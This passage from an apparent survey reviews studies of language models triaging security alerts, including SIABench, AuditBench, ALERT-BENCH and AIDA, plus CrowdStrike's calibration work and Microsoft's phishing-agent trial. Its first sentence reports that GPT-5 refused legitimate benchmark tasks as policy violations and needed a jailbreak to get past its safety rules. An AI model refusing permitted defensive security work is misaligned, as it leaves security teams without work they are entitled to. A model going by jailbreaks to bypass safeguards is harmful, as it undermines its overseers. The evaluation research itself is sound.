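GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well, but GPT-5 needed a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules, because it rejected some of the benchmark's requests as policy violations. A security team that didn't use one might get the same kind of refusals as Hugging Face's responders did.

The second set has only five real alerts, so catching four of them is consistent with a true recall from about 28% to 99%. The accuracy figures for this set are also less impressive than they look, because a program that dismissed all 35 alerts would score 86%, the same as DeepSeek-Reasoner.

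Small samples are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. GPT-5 dismissed all 80 false alerts, but a model that wrongly flagged 3.7% of false alerts would still have a 5% chance of doing the same. On the supercomputing centre's quietest day, with 24,000 alerts, that error rate would produce nearly 900 false flags, compared with two or three alerts from successful attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 7 of the 80, which would mean about 2,100 false flags on the same day. Although 93% of its flags were correct in the balanced set, only roughly one in 900 would be correct in that day's queue.

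The alerts may also be easier than those in a real queue. The attacks in the first set include password guessing, floods of traffic and a well-known botnet, while the benign traffic includes ordinary audio, video and text. It would be harder to judge an administrator using a tool that intruders favour. A model could also, in principle, have memorised some of the answers in the second dataset, because the data and the times of the attacks have been public for years, and an example alert in the paper keeps its original date and addresses.

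SIABench also contains 25 longer investigations of real attacks, with 229 questions in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 82% of the questions correctly in an average investigation, but it answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25, and GPT-5 did so in 5. One common cause of these incomplete results was that later questions depended on earlier ones, so a model that failed to extract a malicious file from the traffic couldn't answer any other questions about that file.

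### Verdicts and priorities

A model that separates real alerts from false ones may still rank them poorly. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested both skills in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*. They staged attacks and ordinary work in a small lab network monitored by Wazuh's software, and selected 178 of the resulting alerts, 104 real and 74 false. They gave each alert separately to eight models, using a short prompt to ask for a verdict and a priority. The table gives the results for the five OpenAI models.

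| Model | Version tested | Real alerts called false | False alerts called real | High or critical alerts ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 5.8% | 70% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 4.8% | 73% | 17% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | February 2025 | 6.7% | 34% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 29.8% | 30% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 17.3% | 54% | 47% |

The other three models were DeepSeek-Chat (March 2025), DeepSeek-Reasoner (May 2025) and Olmo 3.1 (December 2025).

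GPT-4o mini underrated the fewest urgent alerts, but only because it rated so many alerts as urgent. It rated 94 of the 178 as high or critical, compared with 30 in the answer key. An analyst with time for 30 alerts would have to choose among those 94 without further guidance from the model.

The answer key for priorities has a serious weakness, because it consists of the severity levels that Wazuh's software had assigned, which the researchers hid from the models. If a model recognised a high-severity alert as a false alarm and gave it low priority, the test counted this as a mistake. The 30% for GPT-4o therefore measures disagreement with Wazuh's rules, not the share of dangerous attacks that would end up at the bottom of the queue.

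A linear support vector machine, a much simpler program that gives weights to the words in an alert, had the best overall score (F1) for verdicts. It had an advantage because it learned from labelled alerts from the same lab, while the language models received no examples. It might do worse on attacks unlike those in its training data. Still, a team with a few hundred labelled alerts should try such a program before paying for a language model.

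### False alarms in host logs

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuditBench, which tests models on audit logs. These logs are an operating system's record of which processes opened files, started programs or made connections. The researchers staged 25 of the benchmark's 51 scenarios and took the other 26 from a public dataset released by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

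The models had four tasks: deciding whether an alert was real, and finding signs of persistence (ways for an intruder to get back in), lateral movement (spreading to another host) and exfiltration (stealing data). The researchers split the logs into chunks, usually of 400 lines, and the models judged each chunk separately.

All five models flagged all five attacks in the alert task on the DARPA data. The table shows how many benign chunks they flagged and how they did on lateral movement.

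| Model | Released | Benign chunks flagged (of 145) | Lateral movements found (of 19) | False reports of lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 24 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 115 | 7 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 116 | 6 | 33 |

The two Gemini models' perfect recall on the alert task is almost no evidence of skill. A model got credit for an attack if it flagged any chunk of its log, and each attack log had three to seven chunks. A program that flagged 80% of chunks at random would have about a 99% chance of catching all five attacks. GPT-5's result is much better evidence of skill, although its 12 false flags came from less than seven minutes of benign logs.

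The lateral movement results matter most for ranking hosts, because the model had to name the host that the intruder was moving to. Each log covered only the 20 seconds around the attack, yet the best model missed 12 of the 19 movements. In the five staged scenarios, both Gemini models found all five movements, but GPT-5 found only one. Exfiltration was easier to detect, and GPT-5 found all seven thefts across both parts of the benchmark, with three false reports.

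Anand and colleagues also checked whether the models made the same mistakes. Across the four tasks, 350 false positives came from only one or two models, and 19 came from four or more. In 18 of those 19, the models relied heavily on suspicious-looking names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". In 17, they also cited the sequence of events, such as which program had started which. Four of the 19 could have worried a human analyst too, since they involved activity such as switching off integrity checks.

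The researchers suggest combining several models to reduce false alarms, because the models' errors overlap so little. This could greatly reduce recall. If a team had required four of the five models to agree, it would have found at most two of the 19 lateral movements, because any four models include GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick, and each of those found only one. The researchers did not analyse whether the models missed the same attacks, since a missed attack leaves no output to compare.

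The models made different errors when the log format changed. In scenarios that they received in two formats, they made 75 false positives, only one of which appeared in both.

When the models found an attack, their explanations were usually right. Another model compared the explanations with descriptions of the attacks and scored them from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.8 for the alert task and between 4.2 and 4.6 for the others. Two of the researchers rated 30 of the explanations, and the scoring model's ratings were within one point of theirs 93% of the time. But a good explanation for a correct verdict doesn't help a reviewer recognise a wrong verdict, and the benchmark didn't score the explanations for false alarms or missed attacks. In one false alarm, Gemini 2.5 Pro called the task's name "the most damning evidence", which sounds as convincing as an explanation of a real attack.

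### Naming infected hosts from summarised logs

The logs from a whole incident are often too long for a model to read. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that condenses them first. It uses fixed queries to search the logs and summarise the matches, for example by counting the accounts that logged in from each network address. When an analyst asks a question, the system gives a model the seven summaries closest in meaning to the question.

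In one exercise, a malware infection left 3,694 log records. One summary showed an internal address contacting a suspicious server, another linked that address to a user and a workstation, and a third showed the same address downloading a script. The model used the shared address to connect the three summaries and name the infected host.

The researchers tested eight models on 17 such exercises with published solutions. They also asked the models to list the attacker's steps in a staged attack against Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers.

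| Model | Released | Malware exercises: average recall | Active Directory: steps found (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 94% | 25 (96%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 or later | 89% | 25 (96%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 81% | 21 (81%) |
| Cisco Foundation-Sec-8B | April 2025 | 71% | 21 (81%) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 69% | 18 (69%) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 68% | 15 (58%) |
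| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 67% | 16 (62%) |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 64% | 12 (46%) |

GPT-5.2 was one of the weakest models, although it was the newest. It took about two seconds per question, compared with 13 for Claude Sonnet 4, so it may have run with little or no reasoning.

Precision on the Active Directory attack was 100%, meaning every step the models listed had happened. But all three periods the models analysed contained an attack, so the test can't show what they would report during a quiet period. The researchers had also developed their queries for the kinds of attack in the test and checked them against known attack data. The nine queries produced nine short summaries, which all fitted into the prompt, so the system didn't have to choose among them.

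To see what retrieval added, the researchers gave six of the models raw logs from the exercise with 3,694 records. Each model received between 22 and 158 records, or 0.6% to 4.3% of the total. The models identified the infected host but missed every malicious domain and server, because they received only the earliest records and the attack came later. Recall was 38% to 50%, compared with 56% to 100% with retrieval. GPT-5.2 received only 22 records, as many as GPT-4, although GPT-5.2 can read far more. The comparison shows the danger of cutting off a log, but it doesn't show that newer models need this particular system.

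The summaries can lose evidence too. In one exercise, a query kept only the ten most frequent results, which removed the eleventh of the attackers' server addresses without warning. Elastic's limit of ten hosts can lose a compromised host in the same way. In an exercise with three infected hosts, a 20,000-character limit on the prompt cut off so much evidence that recall was 27%. Raising the limit to 60,000 characters brought recall to 98%.

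### Confidence scores and actual accuracy

If software closes alerts without an analyst's review, its confidence score may be the only safeguard against dismissing an attack, so the score needs to be well calibrated. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes CrowdStrike's attempt to build a model with a trustworthy score.

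They trained Nemotron 3 Nano, an open-weight model that Nvidia released in December 2025, on 388,336 Windows host alerts that human analysts had labelled malicious or benign. The model learned to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Each alert came with a good deal of evidence, including the parent and grandparent processes, how common the file was and, in some cases, notes from CrowdStrike's human threat hunters.

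A common measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the word it chooses as its verdict. This fails when the model reasons first, because it has already written something like "this is malicious" before it gives the verdict. It then assigns "malicious" a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

CrowdStrike therefore trained a second copy of the model to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and to answer "correct" or "incorrect". The estimated probability that the verdict is correct is

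$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{e^{\ell_c} + e^{\ell_i}}$$

where $\ell_c$ and $\ell_i$ are the log-probabilities that this second model assigns to the two answers. The researchers used two weeks of alerts to find the lowest score at which the verdicts were still accurate enough. They then applied the same cut-offs to 42,686 alerts from the following week.

| Verdict and confidence level | Correct in the two weeks used to set the cut-off | Correct in the following week | Share of all such alerts covered in the following week |
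|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, high | 98.0% | 90.8% | 64.8% |
| Benign, medium | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.0% |
| Malicious, high | 99.0% | 98.9% | 53.0% |
| Malicious, medium | 92.6% | 92.5% | 82.2% |

The scores for malicious verdicts held up almost perfectly, but those for benign verdicts did not. CrowdStrike's analysts had said they would be comfortable closing alerts automatically if 98% of the benign verdicts were right, which would mean 20 malicious alerts in every 1,000 closed. A week later, 92 of every 1,000 alerts closed this way would have been malicious.

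The paper's other figures imply that about 61% of the alerts were malicious, far more than in most queues. If so, the system would have closed roughly 1,100 malicious alerts in one week. That is about 4% of the malicious alerts, twice the usual tolerance that Ndichu and colleagues report. In a queue with fewer attacks, a larger share of its benign verdicts would be right, but the system could still miss the same share of attacks.

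CrowdStrike also trained a version that gave a verdict without reasoning. Its high-confidence benign verdicts were still 98.3% correct in the later week, but they covered only 21.8% of benign alerts. The reasoning system would have closed three times as many benign alerts, but also about 17 times as many malicious ones. The researchers recommend monitoring the system and recalibrating it regularly. To do that, a team would have to keep checking some of the alerts the system closes.

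Without its special training, the second model gave scores that clustered around 0.73, and no cut-off could pick out a group of benign verdicts that was 98% correct. Elastic's host rule also relies on confidence from a model without such training. CrowdStrike's result may not apply to it, because the rule uses a number that the model writes in its answer, but the result is a good reason to test the rule's cut-off of 0.7 on real alerts.

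The complete system gave the right verdict on 82.6% of the later alerts. Training may not have been the only way to reach that accuracy. Early in the project, an automated search for better prompts produced one with fixed numerical rules that was right on 87.5% of the tuning data. The fully trained model was right on 87.7% of a sample of the same data. CrowdStrike rejected the prompt because its rules were brittle and its explanations didn't help analysts. The results for the later week don't include it.

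General-purpose models did worse than the trained system on a sample of 1,000 alerts. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) flagged 47% of the malicious ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) 51% and Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) 31%. The untrained Nemotron 3 Nano flagged 67%, and the larger Nemotron 3 Super (March 2026) flagged 50%. Some of the gap may come from different criteria for what counts as malicious, since the trained model had learned the criteria CrowdStrike's analysts use.

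In AuditBench, by contrast, the main problem was too much suspicion, so a team can't assume that language models err on the side of caution. It has to test its chosen model on its own alerts and learn how its analysts respond to confidence scores, which Microsoft has studied in a separate trial.

### Variation between runs

A model can also give different answers to the same question. *Choose your fighter* (Bianco, 2026) reports that Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models examined 80,054 log records and judged whether they were real or synthetic. Some combinations that usually did well occasionally had a poor run. More reasoning often raised the cost without improving the result, and sometimes made it worse.

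This task isn't triage, and the records were always synthetic, so a model that called everything synthetic would have scored best. But the models used many of the same tools and techniques as in an investigation. Jajodia and colleagues found similar variation when they ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both from 2024) three times on SIABench's longer investigations. The models didn't always use the same commands for similar questions, and one wrong command could change the final answer. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only two alerts on the first set of SIABench alerts, so another run might reverse their order.

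## A test in which the model must search for the evidence

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that gives a language model one alert and access to a SIEM. The model decides what to search for and when to stop, then dismisses or escalates the alert. In SIABench, the researchers had already picked out the network traffic around each alert. GPT-4.1 missed at least 40% of the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH with each of five common ways of organising its work. Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that missed 3%.

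### One alert and a searchable SIEM

The logs come from the Austrian Institute of Technology's *AIT Log Data Set V2.0* (2022). The institute built eight test networks, each resembling a small company's, with a mail server, a file share, a WordPress website and a firewall. Simulated employees used each network for four to six days, during which the institute launched an attack. Tsegai and colleagues replayed one network's logs through Wazuh's software, which raised alerts about both the attack and the ordinary activity. The model could not see the labels that identify the attack.

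Their main sample contains 1,247 alerts from four days.

| Detection rule | Attack alerts | Benign alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated web server errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Successful email log-in | 0 | 433 |
| General network intrusion alert | 0 | 275 |
| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| All other rules | 2 | 41 |
| Total | 225 | 1,022 |

Most of the attack alerts came from an intruder guessing web page addresses (126) or scanning WordPress for weaknesses (94). Three came from a scan for network services, and two from the intruder gaining administrator rights.

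The attack alerts are so uniform that a simple program would have outperformed every system in the study, including AIDA. If it had escalated every alert from the two web-error rules and dismissed the rest, it would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The program would do badly on a real website, where harmless visitors also cause errors. The model also had no labelled examples from which to learn the pattern.

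The model could fetch alerts by rule, host and time, search for an address or user name, count alerts by a chosen field, and look for spikes or rare combinations. It could also look up which host an alert came from.

### Five ways of investigating

All five methods used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Some of the counts in the table follow from rates in the paper.

| Method | How the model works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Benign alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
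|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and gives a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Reads each result before choosing the next search, up to five | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

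The simplest method did best. It also used the fewest tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), about 5,000 per alert compared with 33,000 for CoVe.

The methods often missed different alerts. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five, so at least one method caught each of the other 199 (88%). A team that ran all five and escalated every alert that any of them flagged would have sent analysts those 199 attack alerts and 143 benign ones. The model could therefore recognise most of the attack alerts, but whether it did depended on how it investigated.

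### Why wrong dismissals look reliable

Direct-Prompt dismissed 1,112 alerts, of which 1,021 (92%) were benign, but it missed 40% of the attack alerts.

The dismissals look good mainly because 82% of the alerts were benign to begin with. Even CoVe's dismissals were 86% correct, although it missed 70% of the attack alerts. The share of dismissals that are correct, known as the negative predictive value (NPV), is

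$$\text{NPV} = \frac{s(1-\pi)}{s(1-\pi) + (1-r)\pi}$$

where *π* is the share of alerts that come from attacks, *r* is recall and *s* is the share of benign alerts that the system dismisses. For Direct-Prompt, *π* is 0.18, *r* is 0.596 and *s* is 0.999, which gives 0.92.

As attacks become rarer, the NPV approaches 100% even if recall stays the same. If only 1% of alerts came from attacks, 99.6% of Direct-Prompt's dismissals would be correct, but it would still miss 40% of the attack alerts. If attacks caused less than about 5% of alerts, Direct-Prompt would meet the 98% standard that CrowdStrike's analysts set for closing alerts automatically.

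### Empty searches read as signs of safety

Tsegai and colleagues examined the records of all 6,235 investigations to find out why the model missed so many attack alerts. ReAct dismissed 69 of the 70 attack alerts for which its searches found no records (98.6%), and 47 of the 155 for which at least one search found something (30.3%). The corresponding figures for Direct-Prompt were 80% and 28%. On benign alerts, finding records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

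In the four-host example, Host 4 was ranked too low because an empty result was counted as evidence of safety. The same mistake is possible in this test, where a search may return nothing because the model looked for the wrong name or the wrong hour.

Dismissing an alert after finding no records is usually correct, which makes the habit hard to notice. Across the five methods, the model did this for 1,148 alerts. It was right about 937 of them, but the other 211 were attack alerts.

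Further searches often led to worse decisions. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Two empty searches may not be independent evidence, since a second search for the same wrong name will fail for the same reason as the first.

These figures show an association, and alerts with little activity around them may be harder to judge. Empty searches also can't explain every miss, because the model had found at least one record in 391 of the 602 investigations in which it missed an attack alert. An experiment that withholds evidence can test the cause more directly. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) did this with agents deciding whether to act, and found that they responded more to a conflicting claim from the requester than to missing evidence alone.

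Better error messages would solve only part of the problem. According to research cited in *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), an explicit error message stops models from inventing results when some kinds of tool fail. But a search tool can't detect that it has missed the right record. The empty results in ALERT-BENCH came from searches that had run correctly.

### Self-review that did more harm than good

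Self-Refine, in which the model reviews its own work, changed 95 verdicts. It corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made 79 correct ones wrong, mostly by escalating alerts the model had correctly dismissed. CoVe corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, and the number of attack alerts caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had found no new records and only reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

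The reviews were better than random. Before its review, Self-Refine had 1,130 correct verdicts and 117 wrong ones. The review changed 14% of the wrong verdicts and 7% of the correct ones. It still made the results worse overall because there were almost ten times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones, and a review of mostly correct work has to be very selective to improve it. CoVe changed 21% of its wrong verdicts and 12% of its correct ones.

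This may help explain why self-review does better on ordinary reasoning tests. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that Self-Refine raised the average score of several models from 19% to 41% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Because 81% of the first answers were wrong, the models had far more wrong answers to correct than right answers to spoil. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) also found that self-review generally improved results, although on two hard tests it changed as many as 13% of all answers from right to wrong.

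A model may also review its own text poorly. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes research in which models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when the errors appeared to come from elsewhere. This is a reason to give the review to a model that hasn't seen the original reasoning.

### How much evidence a dismissal needs

A wrong dismissal usually costs more than a needless escalation, so a system should be more certain before it dismisses an alert. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is part of an attack, *M* the cost of missing it and *E* the cost of a needless escalation. Dismissal has the lower expected cost only if

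$$p < \frac{E}{E + M}$$

If missing an attack is 50 times as harmful as a needless escalation, the system should dismiss an alert only when *p* is below about 2%. Of the alerts that the five methods dismissed after finding no records, 18% were attack alerts. Dismissing that group would make sense only if a miss were less than 4.4 times as harmful as a needless escalation.

None of the five methods required more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate one. They made roughly as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation, and four of the five had fewer successful searches before a dismissal. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, and CoVe averaged 1.68 and 2.55. This finding partly overlaps with the empty-search problem, because a model that dismisses alerts after empty searches will have fewer successful searches before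 its dismissals.

### How AIDA works

AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) divides an investigation among three roles, each played by a language model, and an ordinary program that runs the searches.

1. **Search.** The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. The program runs them and records in a shared log whether each one found records, found nothing or failed.
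2. **Commit.** The Strategist must state a verdict, cite the records that support it and give a confidence score.
3. **Challenge.** The Adversary receives the alert, the verdict and the records, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for records that contradict the verdict and for missing evidence that could change it.
4. **Judge.** The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the records. It either makes the final decision or names the missing evidence and orders another round of searches. There are at most three rounds.

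The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either a benign explanation supported by evidence or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the alert. The Strategist's instructions include "Treat dismissal as the higher-stakes decision". Under the same instructions, an empty search is not evidence of safety, and the Strategist should try other search terms and time windows.

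In one example, an employee's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist called this an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary pointed out that the records contained no failed log-ins and no log-ins from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert. But an intruder with a stolen password and control of that computer could leave the same records, so a real team might want to ask the employee about the log-ins.

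On the main sample, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 benign ones. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 18% for a perfect system. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert on average. At that rate, the 24,000 alerts of a quiet day at the supercomputing centre would cost about $2,600, compared with less than $400 for the cheapest of the five methods.

### Where the improvement came from

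The Adversary and the Judge did not recover any of the missed attacks. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all of which would have escalated benign alerts. The Strategist's verdicts alone would therefore have had the same 3.1% miss rate, but would have escalated 43 benign alerts instead of 12. With GPT-4.1, the Judge never ordered a second round.

Tsegai and colleagues also removed parts of AIDA and tested each version on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack.

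| Version | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | Benign alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| Full AIDA | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attack alerts than the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. Only the version without a Judge had a statistically significant difference from the full system, a lower F1 score. The experiment can't show whether the Adversary helps. A team that cares most about missed attacks might prefer the version without the Adversary, but it missed only two fewer attack alerts than the full system.

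So most of the improvement over the five earlier methods came from how the Strategist worked. Its searches were more successful. Only ten of AIDA's 225 attack investigations had any empty search, and none ended without records, while every other method had at least 97 investigations with an empty search. AIDA also made about twice as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation. The Strategist's instructions, the way the program presented results, or both could be responsible. Giving Direct-Prompt the same instructions could have separated these causes, but the ablations (the tests with parts removed) don't include this.

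An empty search was still a sign that AIDA might have missed an attack. It missed four of the ten attack alerts for which a search returned nothing, and three of the other 215.

### AIDA with open-weight models

On the same 300 alerts, AIDA had four misses and one false alarm with either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters. A team could run a model of this size on its own machines, as Hugging Face recommends.

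Larger models did worse than the Qwen model. GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 of the 54 attack alerts and Llama 3.1 70B missed 13. Gemma 4 31B missed none, but it escalated 31 benign alerts. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model nearly the same size as the Qwen model, missed 49. When the Judge ordered more rounds of searching, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 wrong verdicts but changed 33 correct ones to wrong, so more searching helps only if the model can use the results.

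### CORTEX

CORTEX, the system with four labels for alerts that need no action, also divides triage among several agents. One agent decides which kinds of investigation an alert needs, such as for a suspicious log-in or a new account. Others follow a set procedure for each kind and query the SIEM. For example, one looks for log-ins more than 500 miles apart with too little time to travel between them. A final agent combines the findings and escalates the alert if any investigation warrants it. Several benign findings therefore can't override one that shows an attack, whereas they could under Self-Consistency's majority rule.

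Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from real SOCs. Its F1 score for alerts that needed action was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. CORTEX took about two and a half minutes per alert, while the single agent took 45 seconds, and it used nearly six times as many tokens.

The paper also reports that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. Its definition of this rate is unclear. Read literally, it counts wrong dismissals instead of false alarms. The paper gives no separate figure for recall, so readers can't tell how many attacks CORTEX missed. Where CORTEX would label an alert "undetermined" and take no action, AIDA's Judge is supposed to request more evidence or escalate if the alert itself looks suspicious.

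### One attack and one older model

All 225 attack alerts in the main sample come from a single attack that lasted 98 minutes on one night. Even CoVe escalated 67 of them, so an analyst using any of the five methods would probably have discovered the intrusion. A 40% miss rate is more dangerous when an attack sets off only one or two alerts.

The sample contains little evidence about such attacks. The Austrian Institute of Technology lists password cracking and data theft among the attacks it launched in its test networks, but the main sample has no alerts from either. AIDA caught one of the five attack alerts that didn't come from web scanning. It missed all three from the service scan and one of the two in which the intruder gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but the result is a reason not to assume that 3.1% applies to later stages of an attack.

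AIDA's designers also tested it on the data that inspired its design. They adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same network. Those instructions tell the Strategist that in reconnaissance and scanning, the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack. The advice is sensible, but it also suits a sample in which 98% of the attack alerts come from web scanning.

The researchers also tested AIDA, with the same instructions, on another of the institute's networks. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts there and escalated two of 317 benign ones. This is encouraging, although 19 out of 20 is consistent with a true recall as low as 75%, and they didn't run the five earlier methods on that network for comparison. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that the intruder had tried only once. It found only the original alert, and neither the Adversary nor the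 Judge objected to the dismissal.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, and OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it will shut it down on 14 January 2027. The test logs may also have been in its training data, because they had been public since 2022 and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2024. Its poor results with the five methods suggest that any exposure to them didn't help much.

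### Newer models in other search tests

Newer models can search logs well when they have a specific question to answer. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models 31 questions about two staged attacks and let them search the logs in Splunk, a widely used SIEM. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points with about six tool calls per attempt. DeepSeek V4 Flash made about 53 calls per attempt and earned 73.9%, so more searching did not mean better results in this test either.

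The questions and logs have been public for years, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points from the questions alone. Claude Fable 5's scores are better evidence of skill at searching, because it earned 88.4% with tools and 14.6% without them. But the questions all assume that an attack took place, so the test doesn't measure how often these models would wrongly dismiss one.

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's cloud division did test whether an agent dismisses alerts correctly. They staged 794 cases in cloud systems and ran their own agent on them. It missed 14 of 475 attacks, or 2.9%, and raised false alarms in 85 of 319 benign cases. Like AIDA's result, this one was reported by the system's makers, but it also suggests that a model can search for evidence without missing 40% of attacks. The agent found only 42% of the further evidence that engineers expected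 in the attack cases, so a responder who relied on it could correctly confirm an attack and still not learn everything the intruder had reached.

Models do much worse without an alert or a question to start from. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, gave five models between 75,000 and 135,000 Windows log records at a time and told them to find the malicious events. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of those events on average. The models had to give the exact time of each event, which is more than a responder needs to identify a compromised host. The result therefore doesn't mean the model would overlook 96% of compromised hosts.

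## Microsoft's trial of analysts working with a model's verdicts

ALERT-BENCH and similar tests measure a model working alone. In many security teams, a person sees the model's verdict and makes the final decision, so the number of missed attacks also depends on how that person responds. Microsoft measured this in a trial that randomly assigned some analysts to work with an AI agent. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that analysts with the agent found several times as many malicious emails per minute. But when the agent had wrongly called a malicious email benign, they missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent.

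### Three groups and 25 emails each

Phishing emails are meant to trick recipients into revealing a password or opening a malicious file. Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and most of those reported are harmless. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent uses a language model to label each reported email malicious or non-malicious and to write a short reason. In normal use, it closes the reports it labels non-malicious, so analysts review only the rest. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol.

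In the trial, 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft each received 25 emails from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had judged 11 of the 93 malicious.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What the analysts saw of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Blind | 59 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Nothing |
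| Aware | 56 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Its verdicts, its reasons and its usual accuracy |

For each email, the analysts could open a folder containing a screenshot, the text, the links and a safe copy of any attachment. They then answered "malicious" or "not malicious" and couldn't go back. In the Aware group, the main screen showed the model's verdict, and a separate file in the folder gave the reason for it.

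The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono added mistakes for analysts to catch. Ten malicious emails had versions with a false "non-malicious" verdict and a reason taken from a similar harmless email. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the reason written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Five harmless emails had false "malicious" verdicts.

Every analyst's queue contained five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones. The agent had wrongly cleared one of the malicious emails and wrongly flagged one of the harmless ones, so its precision and recall were both 80%, close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. The Aware group learned in advance that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct, which was exactly true of their queues.

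Analysts who worked in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on their rank for speed and accuracy combined. They scored four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email.

### Phishing emails as a stand-in for hosts

The task resembles ranking hosts during an incident. In both, most items are harmless, the evidence is scattered over several files, and an attack that the model marks benign may get no further attention. The analysts were professionals judging real emails, so the trial is a better guide to a SOC than an experiment with students and invented alerts.

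But the evidence about an email (its text, links and attachments) is all in one folder, and an analyst can usually reach a verdict in two or three minutes. The evidence about a host may be on other machines or may never have existed, as with Host 4. A responder also has to revise earlier judgements as an incident unfolds, whereas the analysts in the trial could not return to an email.

Mistakes also have different consequences for emails and hosts. Someone has already found a reported email suspicious, and other recipients may report the same campaign. A compromised host has no such reports to draw attention to it, and the intruder can move to other hosts while the first remains at the bottom of a list. The trial is therefore useful evidence of how analysts react to a verdict, but its error rates don't apply directly to hosts.

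### More malicious emails per minute

Bono calculated how many malicious emails analysts would find per minute if they reviewed only the emails the agent had flagged. The table compares this rate with that of the Control group, which reviewed every email.

| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Malicious emails found per minute, compared with Control | Share of the gain from skipping "benign" emails |
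|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

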